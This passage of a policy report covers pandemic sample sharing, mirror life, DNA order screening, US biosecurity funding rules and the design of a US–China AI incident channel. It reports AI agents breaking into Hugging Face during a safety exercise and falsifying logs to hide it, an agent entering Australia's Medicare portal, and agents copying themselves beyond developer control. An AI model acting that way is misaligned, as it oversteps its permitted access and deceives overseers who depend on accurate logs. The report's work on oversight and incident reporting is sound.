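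The annex is meant to solve a problem that became obvious in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to the WHO. Its officials had learned that foreign companies could turn the samples into vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under the new agreement, countries would share samples and genetic data quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, tests and medicines they made during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices.

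If those manufacturers made a billion vaccine doses in the first six months, the WHO would get up to 200 million, enough to give one dose to about one person in forty. That would protect many of the world's health workers, but most people in poor countries would still have to wait. Their governments understandably want firm terms before they promise to share.

The negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks had failed to produce an agreement by November. More rounds are due in January, February and March, and the new deadline is the World Health Assembly in May 2027. The WHO's director-general praised the political support for the annex, but negotiators have not yet agreed on who must provide what.

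The hardest question is what a company must sign before it can use the data. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes an African proposal under which states or regions would keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would need one contract with the country or regional hub for access, and another with the WHO for sharing benefits. This would give African governments bargaining power, but it could slow vaccine work in the first days of an outbreak unless everyone had already signed the contracts.

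The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and has no vote on any of this. American drug companies could still join as participating manufacturers, so the WHO should write terms that a company can accept without its government's help.

### Mirror life

Most attempts to control dangerous biology begin after somebody has done the dangerous work, but efforts to control mirror life began earlier. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right glove, but nature uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made mirror life, a whole organism built from them.

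In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural bacteria. They feared that these bacteria could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and that few natural predators could eat them. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. Several of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves, which made the warning more credible.

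In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee, a group of independent experts, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, though its advice is not binding. Chinese and American experts called for a ban at an unofficial meeting in Beijing that November. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that makes germs more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category.

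A funding ban doesn't stop research that others pay for. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that American rules mostly don't cover privately funded research, except work with certain listed germs and toxins. According to the new policy, stopping all such work would require a new law. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't close this gap, because it prohibits a mirror germ made as a weapon but not one that a scientist makes out of curiosity.

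Critics can object that a careless ban might stop work on mirror-image medicines. This is a reason to draft the ban carefully, since a rule can forbid organisms that reproduce while still allowing work on single molecules. Critics can also object that nobody has shown the danger to be real and that nobody can test it safely. This objection is weaker, because governments can lift the ban after losing some years of research if the warning turns out to be wrong, but there may be no way to get the organism back if the warning is right and somebody has already released it.

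A ban also requires people to give up little while nobody has made a mirror organism. Officials could check whether other technologies are at a similarly early stage, because agreement is much easier while few people would have to stop their work. Mirror life is an unusually favourable case, though, because its main benefits don't require the dangerous step, and few AI capabilities allow such a clear separation between benefits and dangers.

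### Checking DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order for thousands of laboratories. Many of these companies check whether an order matches a dangerous germ and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Experts on AI and biology value these checks because they come at one of the few points where someone with a plan on a computer has to deal with another person. At a meeting of more than 50 such experts in Washington in June 2025, several pointed to the checks as a particularly useful safeguard, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

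The checks work best if nearly every supplier in every country makes them. Suppose 80% of suppliers check their customers, and a criminal tries four at random. There is about a 59% chance that at least one of them doesn't check. If 95% of suppliers check, the chance falls to about 19%. Even with 80% coverage, the criminal's chance of buying without being checked would be 20% if the first supplier to refuse the order could alert all the others and they acted on the warning.

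Governments have mostly used their own buying power to get suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Under a US framework from 2024, scientists who spend federal money on synthetic DNA were to buy it only from suppliers that do so. In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework, so foreign suppliers that had prepared for the American rules had to wait to learn which of them would remain. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission has since proposed binding rules for the EU.

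A single screening standard would help both companies that sell across borders and the governments that inspect them. Officials could agree on who counts as a legitimate customer, how long to keep records, and whom to call about a suspicious order without publishing a shared list of worrying sequences. They could then send harmless test orders to suppliers in each other's countries and compare how many got through. The Beijing experts' condition that screening follow each country's own laws allows this kind of agreement, but it also allows very weak laws.

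AI makes the checks more important and perhaps less reliable. The Washington meeting distinguished between chatbots, which may give more people access to knowledge that used to require training, and specialised design tools, which may let experts attempt things they could not do before. A new design might not resemble anything on a list of known dangers, so suppliers will have to judge what a sequence could do as well as what it resembles. At the August 2026 session in Geneva, Meyer cited recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

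The limited evidence on how much AI helps an attacker is often out of date. One participant in Washington noted that studies shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Participants suggested disclosing new results selectively, much as Canada's AI institute proposed for tests of models.

Governments have not settled where to discuss AI-enabled biology. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on the subject as disconnected from reality. He is probably right that a new treaty is unlikely soon, given how long members of the Biological Weapons Convention have argued over a science panel. But his argument doesn't rule out much less ambitious steps, such as the INHR group's request that the convention give its members expert advice on AI, which the proposed panel could provide. The US–China dialogue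 is another possible forum, since Bessent has already proposed the subject.

### American money in foreign laboratories

The largest joint programme on dangerous germs grew out of the Soviet collapse. In the 1990s the Pentagon began paying to secure and dismantle former weapons facilities. Its Biological Threat Reduction Program later helped health and veterinary laboratories in many countries lock up dangerous samples, train staff and detect outbreaks. It has worked with Ukraine's health ministry under a 2005 agreement. In Georgia it built a public health laboratory, the Lugar Center, which the government now runs.

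The programme is politically vulnerable because a defence ministry pays for it. Russia has for years accused the United States of using these laboratories to develop weapons, and it repeated the charge loudly after invading Ukraine in 2022. That September it made its case at a special meeting of the convention's members, but the meeting reached no agreed conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia; the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

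Russia's evidence for its claim of a biological weapons programme in Ukraine has persuaded few other governments. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN was not aware of any such programme and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. The lack of inspectors therefore hurt the accused countries too, because nobody could clear them with the same authority as a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

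Georgia found a partial substitute in 2018 when, after similar accusations, it invited experts from other countries to tour the Lugar Center and talk to its staff. The experts reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful work, but Russia declined to take part. Voluntary visits can reassure undecided governments, but they do little to sway a government that benefits from the accusation.

Officials running such a programme could reduce suspicion by putting a health agency in charge where possible, publishing the contracts and inviting foreign visitors before anyone complains. Soldiers may still have to do some of the work, such as guarding a store of anthrax. The Working Group's text on confidence-building also matters because Russia wants members to declare their military laboratories abroad, and the United States might gain more from declaring its own than from arguing about the proposal.

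#### The funding limits of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop funding dangerous biological research in what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) calls "countries of concern like China and Iran", and in countries with too little oversight. He and many of his officials believe that COVID escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where American grants had supported some research, though scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the virus's origin.

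The policy of July 2026 turns that order into rules:

| Research with federal money | Rule |
|---|---|
| Makes a germ more dangerous, at home or abroad | Prohibited |
| Might do so | Allowed only after review by an independent body |
| Any life sciences work in a country of concern, or abroad with a listed person or institution | Prohibited |
| Potentially threatening work in another country with weak oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

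Under the new US gain-of-function policy, a scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes subject to restrictions must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the starting date, which roughly matches the 120-day deadline for officials to list the people and institutions of concern. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and Trump's earlier suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until they have done so and the review system exists.

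Supporters reasonably argue that a government should not pay for experiments abroad that it would forbid at home, and that it can't easily inspect a laboratory in a hostile country. The main objection is that a foreign laboratory that loses American money may continue the research with other funds, and American officials then lose their right to ask how it handles its samples. Experts quoted by Infection Control Today also fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* made a similar complaint about the original order but welcomed parts of it.

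Which side is right depends largely on how much influence the grants gave American funders over foreign laboratories. The ban gives up something valuable if a funder could make a laboratory change its practices, but little if the funder only received an annual report. Officials could find out by checking how often past grants led a foreign laboratory to fix a fault.

The ban also limits what the United States and China can do together on AI. The policy generally allows research done only on computers, including the design of biological AI models, but not if it involves a listed foreign institution. An American university could not use a federal life sciences grant to study safeguards for such models with a laboratory in China. Officials who want joint work on that subject will have to rely on parallel studies, private money or talks that involve no research.

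For other countries, the risk assessment could discourage agencies from funding safety improvements where they are most needed. The laboratories with the weakest oversight are often the ones that most need help with locks, training and record-keeping. Agencies should distinguish in their guidance between paying for safety and paying for experiments.

### Talks between close allies

Two governments that trust each other can do much of this work without waiting for multilateral talks in Geneva. During the Biden administration, Britain and the United States set up a Strategic Dialogue on Biological Security, led by the Cabinet Office and the White House. Its agenda included early warning of outbreaks, research on vaccines and treatments, and the responsible development of biotechnology. Allies can also share intelligence about a suspected weapons programme.

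Such a dialogue needs people on both sides with the time and clearances to take part. The White House had about 30 biosecurity staff at the end of Biden's term, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026). By August 2026 it relied on a handful, including a part-time employee of RAND and a junior fellow without access to classified information. At times nobody there had worked on biosecurity full-time. That summer OpenAI, whose own work contributes to the danger, briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological threats.

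A British official preparing for the next session should first find out who their contact in Washington would be during an outbreak. The two teams could then spend a day on an exercise in which an unfamiliar disease appears in both countries and a DNA supplier in one recalls an unusual order from the other. They would learn whether the supplier is allowed to share the customer's name.

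## Setting up an incident notification channel

Without an incident channel, a government may learn of a serious technological accident abroad from the press, or mistake it for an attack. Governments already run such channels for nuclear weapons, reactors, outbreaks and asteroids, and officials who want one for AI can copy much of their design.

### What counts as an incident

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to tell each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement also covered unidentified objects that set off missile-warning systems. Its most useful word is "unexplained", because it allowed a government to send a warning before finding the cause.

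An AI version could cover any event, explained or not, that could seriously harm another country and in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control or helps somebody carry out an attack. Officials should add a short list of events that always count. The WHO has such a list for diseases, so a government must report even a single case of smallpox. For AI, the list might include an agent that copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or one that enters another government's systems.

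### Who must report at home

A government can notify others only of incidents it knows about. The operator of an American nuclear reactor must tell the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. But Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator about them. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report incidents, but it can only make recommendations.

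Some states have gone further. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Much of the definition of a critical safety incident depends on death or injury, so a break-in that only exposed data might not qualify.

China's government has broad authority over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin count at least four bodies that share oversight of AI, and some agencies lack the skill to assess an advanced model. Many of the best technical people work at private institutes that can't demand a company's logs. Chinese officials might therefore get a report quickly but struggle to interpret it, while American officials might never get one.

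Mandatory incident reporting could win support from people who oppose other controls. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* covers a forum in Hong Kong where leading Chinese experts rejected American executives' calls to slow AI development. One of them, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, still suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. To make reporting less frightening, American aviation also lets pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, and the regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation reported within ten days. An AI company that reports promptly and fixes the fault could get similar protection.

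### When to tell another government

The WHO's rules give national officials four questions about an outbreak or similar event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. Officials can usually answer them from incomplete information. For example, a pneumonia in one hospital may be clearly unusual and likely to spread before anybody knows how deadly it is.

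Astronomers instead use a numerical threshold. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice when an object more than about ten metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It sent one on 29 January 2025 for 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide that had been discovered a month earlier, because its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%. A threshold works for asteroids because astronomers can calculate their orbits, but nobody can calculate the chance that an escaped AI agent will cause a disaster, so the WHO's questions are a better model for AI.

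Governments must notify the WHO of an event within 24 hours of assessing it. A government could avoid this limit by never finishing the assessment, so the rules also require urgent reports to be assessed within 48 hours. The WHO can also ask about rumours, and the government then has 24 hours to reply. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China provided information on 3 January. The reply was late, but the dated request made the delay visible.

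The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents requires a government to notify "forthwith" any country the radioactive material might reach, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it doesn't set a deadline in hours. Governments wrote it within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union didn't publicly admit that accident for nearly three days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

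An AI agent can attack thousands of computers in a day, so waiting 24 hours to notify others may be too long while an attack continues. Requiring two messages would be better. The government would send the first within about two hours of confirming the attack, without having to explain anything, and the second within 24 hours of the assessment, with whatever explanation it had.

### Who answers the message

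During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, important messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct line the following August. It carried text, which gave translators time and reduced the risk of mishearing. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour. Both governments promised to deliver messages promptly to their leaders. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship off Egypt, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help the ship.

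A message can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia and other countries weeks in advance. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. For AI, the people most likely to misread an incident are those who defend computer networks, so the contact point should probably be a desk at each country's cyber agency, with an AI tester on call. The desk's mandate should also require someone to answer, since the Chinese military did not put through the American defence secretary's hotline call in 2023.

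Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the US–China channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI institutes or new regulatory bodies. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten staff, who would cost $2.5 million a year at $250,000 each. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US agency for testing AI at $15 million, so the agency could hardly pay for these staff without extra money.

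### What a notice leaves out

Under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, a government reports when and where the accident happened, its likely cause, what radioactive material has escaped and how the weather may carry it. It doesn't have to describe the reactor's design in detail, and it can mark some information as confidential. Governments don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may choose to. Far fewer governments would probably have joined the convention if it had covered weapons.

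A notice about an AI incident could give the time, the affected systems, what the agent did and whether it is still active. It should also list signs that defenders can look for, such as the internet addresses the agent used. Neither government would have to reveal how a company trained the model or who found the problem.

The hardest detail to share is the software flaw that let the agent in. A rival could exploit it before it is fixed, but a warning that omits it leaves the rival's hospitals exposed. The sender could tell the software's maintainers first and then tell the other government where to get the fix. If an attack is already spreading through the flaw, the sender should reveal it at once, because attackers already know about it.

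### False alarms

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% within a week. The estimate changed because astronomers were narrowing a wide band of possible paths, not because they had made a mistake. As the band narrowed, the Earth at first took up a larger share of it and later fell outside it. The astronomers had published their threshold in advance and updated their estimates almost daily, so lowering the estimate did them little harm. Each AI notice should likewise give the sender's confidence and the time of the next update, and the sender should formally cancel a warning that turns out to be wrong.

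Officials may want a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, but this has a price. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies send their government 210 incident reports a year, of which ten matter to China:

| Rule | Important incidents notified | Needless notices | Important incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yeses | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Three yeses | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The looser rule produces eight more needless notices and catches three more important incidents. It is better if missing an important incident is at least three times as bad as sending a needless notice, which is surely true for serious accidents. China would get 19 notices a year, or about one every three weeks, which a small team could easily handle. Regular notices would also keep the operators in practice.

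### What Washington and Beijing have settled

The published texts on the channel that American and Chinese trade negotiators arranged in September 2026 cover very few of the decisions above. Alina Maria Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* adds that neither government had explained how the line would work or which agency would use it, and quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi spent little time on AI. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

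| Decision | Public position | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | "Serious" incidents involving a country's own models | A definition or any examples |
| **Reporting at home** | None | Whether companies must report at all |
| **Threshold** | None beyond "serious" | Who judges, and by what test |
| **Time limit** | "Prompt" notice | A number of hours, and when they start |
| **Contact point** | A direct line; Bessent and He Lifeng lead the wider dialogue | Which agency answers, and at what hours |
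| **Content** | None | What a notice must include and may omit |
| **False alarms** | None | How to correct or cancel a notice |

Bessent has become a little more specific about the channel's scope. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September he proposed notices of AI incidents that could threaten national security, without explaining how the system would work. In November he spoke of each country reporting incidents involving its own models. The November version makes it clearer who must send the warning, but it would probably produce far more American notices than Chinese ones.

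Most leading American models run on their developers' computers, where the company can see how customers use them. Most Chinese models are open, so their developers can see very little of what people do with them after release. If China reported no incidents, American officials might think it was concealing them when its developers had not seen any. The two governments could prevent this misunderstanding by requiring a notice from the country where an attack is launched or detected, as well as from the country where the model was built.

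Experts have suggested several triggers for a notification. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that injure people or do great economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

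Triolo's trigger is the easiest to observe and gives the earliest warning, but it would catch many trivial events. Chan's would catch few of these, but notification would come only after the hospital had closed. The governments could use all three triggers, notifying the technical desks of unauthorised access, ministers of serious harm, and the presidents of anything near nuclear command.

AI accidents may also involve armed forces, which hold their own talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese defence officials met on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. Their memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because officials within the US administration disagreed about it. Each government would need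 to know which channel to use if the software on a military drone failed, and the simplest rule is to send the warning through both the military and civilian channels.

### Two incidents from 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models. The company announced the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

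The other incident began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The WHO's questions, adapted to AI, give a clear answer in both cases:

| Question | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the harm serious?** | Yes, because developers in many countries rely on the platform | Uncertain, because it depends on what the agent could see or change |
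| **Is the event unusual?** | Yes, because hundreds of agents worked together | Yes, because a company's agent entered a foreign government's system |
| **Could it spread across borders?** | Yes, because a tampered model could reach users anywhere | Yes, because it had already crossed a border |
| **Could other countries impose restrictions?** | Possibly | Possibly, for example by blocking OpenAI's products |
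| **Result** | Notify | Notify |

In the Hugging Face case, the rule would have required a notice before anybody knew who was responsible. If the US government had begun its assessment on 16 July, it would have had until 18 July to finish and until 19 July to warn other countries. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the source until 20 July, so the first notice could only have described an unexplained attack, and an update would then have named the source. The early notice would still have been more useful than waiting for a known cause, because for at least four days officials in any country could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service.

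The time limit is much less effective for the Medicare portal. If OpenAI had noticed the entry at once and had a legal duty to report it within a day, the US government would have known by 19 June, finished its assessment by 21 June and told Australia by 22 June, after four days instead of 84.

Suppose that OpenAI had no such duty and told the US government on 7 September. The government could have taken the full 48 hours to assess the report and the full 24 hours to send a notice, telling Australia on 10 September. It would have met every limit, but the notice would have arrived 84 days after the entry. A channel between governments doesn't help while a company keeps an incident to itself, however quickly officials pass on messages.

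A duty to report doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, so developers would also have to monitor what their agents do outside the company and keep the logs where the agents can't alter them. The government could test this monitoring by occasionally staging a harmless break-in with a test agent and timing how long the developer takes to report it.

The Medicare case also shows the limits of a two-member channel, because a line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia. The 1986 convention deals with this by letting a government notify affected countries through an international agency. For AI, the Network's members could agree to send each other the same notice the United States and China use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, might object. Stan quotes him warning that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global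 governance". But the members would warn each other of accidents, and each government would still decide what its developers may build.

### False excuses and accusations

A government could misuse the channel to excuse an attack. It might send AI agents into a rival's power grid and then report that a company had lost control of them. Both governments should therefore agree that a notice does not settle who is to blame. The sender should also have to keep the logs and answer specific questions about them. The sender could still lie, but the lie would have to fit the evidence the victim's own investigators found.

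A government might also use the channel to try to learn secrets, by asking whether a rumoured weakness in a rival's model is real. The 1971 agreement allowed requests for information about unexplained nuclear incidents, and an AI channel needs to allow similar requests, but officials could limit them to incidents that left traces in the requesting country.

Using the channel to air old accusations could also undermine it. On 8 September, according to The Straits Times, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. China rejected the charge as groundless. If the US sent such complaints on the incident line, the Chinese officials staffing it would soon start treating US messages as propaganda, so disputes about copying belong in another forum, even when the complaints are justified.

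### Who was responsible

Attribution, or working out who was behind an incident, is hard when an AI agent carries out the attack. An American teenager could use rented computers in Brazil to run an agent built on a Chinese open model. If the agent attacked a hospital, a report that "a Chinese AI attacked a hospital" would be partly true but badly misleading. A notice should state separately which model was involved, who operated it and where the computers were, with a level of confidence for each.

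The logs may also be unreliable, as they were at Hugging Face. A government relying on them could honestly tell a rival that an agent had stopped when it was still active. The first notice should therefore include a request that the other side check its own systems, even if the sender believes the danger is over.

### Reluctance to admit weakness

Governments that report honestly sometimes suffer for it. In November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about the COVID variant later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Officials elsewhere could conclude that it is safer to let another country report first. With AI, a rival may also learn from a notice that a model is more capable than its developer has admitted, or that the reporting country's hospitals are easy to hack. The developer will worry about lawsuits and its share price.

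The receiving government can reduce these drawbacks by promising to keep a notice confidential for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and not to use the notice alone to justify a sanction or trade restriction. It could still act on evidence it found itself. Confidentiality shouldn't stop either government from warning a third country that is in danger. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in times of tension, but that its survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

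The Straits Times reports doubts that two governments so suspicious of each other would use the channel. They can find out at little risk by starting with incidents that are already public. At their next meeting, the American delegation could bring the notice it would have sent about Hugging Face on 19 July, and the Chinese delegation could bring one about an incident of its own. Each delegation would mark the sentences in the other's notice that it could not have acted on. The delegates could then agree on a form for the notices and test it one night without warning the duty officers.

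## Checking whether coordination changes anything

A parliament will eventually ask whether joint work to prevent a catastrophe was worth the money, and the fact that the catastrophe hasn't happened is almost no evidence that it was. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 and the programme either halved that chance or did nothing. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.0% likely if the programme did nothing and 99.5% likely if it worked. An auditor who began with a 50% belief that it worked should therefore end the decade at about 50.1%. Officials need to measure things that happen much more often than catastrophes.

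### Four levels of result

| Level | What it covers | One observable measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Meetings, visits and exercises | Share of planned sessions that took place on the agreed date |
| **Output** | Texts, tests and grants | Share of promised items that members delivered by the deadline |
| **Changed behaviour** | What governments, companies and laboratories do differently | Share of members that have adopted a practice, compared with similar countries outside |
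| **Lower risk** | How hard the disaster has become to cause | Share of staged attacks that succeed |

Activity and output are the easiest to count, so a department that parliament judges by them will hold more meetings and publish more texts. Changes in behaviour and risk are harder to measure because somebody has to record conditions before the work starts and estimate what would have happened without it.

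Suppose several countries agree to make DNA suppliers check their orders. Before the agreement, inspectors place test orders for harmless DNA that resembles a dangerous germ's, and suppliers fill 40% of them. Two years later, suppliers fill 15%, a drop of 25 percentage points. If the figure in similar countries outside the agreement fell from 40% to 30%, about 10 of those points would probably have come anyway, and the agreement probably accounts for the other 15.

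*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* applies similar reasoning to a whole treaty, comparing smoking after governments adopted the convention with what earlier trends predicted. It finds no sign that the treaty sped up the worldwide decline in smoking, although many of the measures the treaty recommends do work in the countries that apply them.

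A cheaper method is to ask the officials who would have made any changes. For the study *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, researchers questioned people in four rich countries about a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad, 11 months after governments adopted it and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had led to no significant change in policy. Officials have little reason to understate their own achievements, so this is fairly convincing.

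Governments' self-reports deserve more suspicion. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that experts routinely question the yearly self-assessments under the International Health Regulations because states can manipulate them. Outside evaluations exist, but they are voluntary.

Some figures are also easy to misread. If governments send five notices through an incident channel one year and fifteen the next, accidents may have tripled, or governments may have become more honest about them. A better measure is the share of publicly known incidents that governments reported through the channel before the press did.

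### Kept promises and easy promises

The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, has reported every year since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit pledges. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the members an average score of 80% on 20 of the 148 pledges that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The scores for the 2024 and 2023 summits were 92% and 96%.

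A member gets 100% for keeping a pledge, 50% for partly keeping it, and nothing for failing or doing the opposite, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that members kept 80% of their promises. In the published scores, members fully kept a pledge in 106 of 160 cases, or about two-thirds.

The pledges that are easiest to keep sometimes commit governments to very little. G7 members scored 81% for "reiterating" their commitment to peace in the Middle East, but only 31% for a promise to write a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, a document anyone could ask to see. In *G7 France*, Dobson found that high compliance on development came from cheap actions within the leaders' direct control. The two AI pledges in the sample concerned small firms and energy systems, so the G7 score does not measure compliance with pledges on extreme risk.

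Company promises are closer to this report's subject. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit to publish policies on severe risks and that four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by late 2025. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first versions before the summit, so it could have prompted at most nine of the twelve policies.

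Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding, and the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop it. But a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting practices that already exist.

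Many companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, so they could take no such step and still keep their word. Some later versions of the documents were weaker than earlier ones, with no clear reason given. Stelling and colleagues judged only the documents, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. To find out whether behaviour has changed, an auditor would need cases in which a company delayed or withheld a model because the model had crossed a threshold.

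Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They turned a set of American pledges from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Some of the companies barely develop models, and others may have good reasons to keep their security secret. The White House could have asked the companies privately, but it had set up no way to monitor the pledges.

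Even a perfect compliance score might show very little. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010) explains that governments are often unsure how much of a burden a promise will be, so they tend to write "shallow" agreements that mostly confirm the status quo. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states generally keep their agreements, but argues that this is often because the agreements require little beyond what states would have done anyway. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons may be one such agreement. A shallow promise can still be useful if it stops a later government from changing course, but an auditor would learn whether it does only when a government tried to.

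### What a signature can hide

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature in April 1972 and became one of the three governments that keep its official text. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines, and used it as cover to greatly expand its weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics couldn't kill.

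In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been that month. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day, which contaminated meat could not explain.

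An auditor who looked only at activity and output would have rated the Soviet Union well while it ran a secret biological weapons programme. Its diplomats attended the Biological Weapons Convention's conferences, and from 1987 it filed the yearly declarations on laboratories. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, and governments can't count on defectors for such information. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

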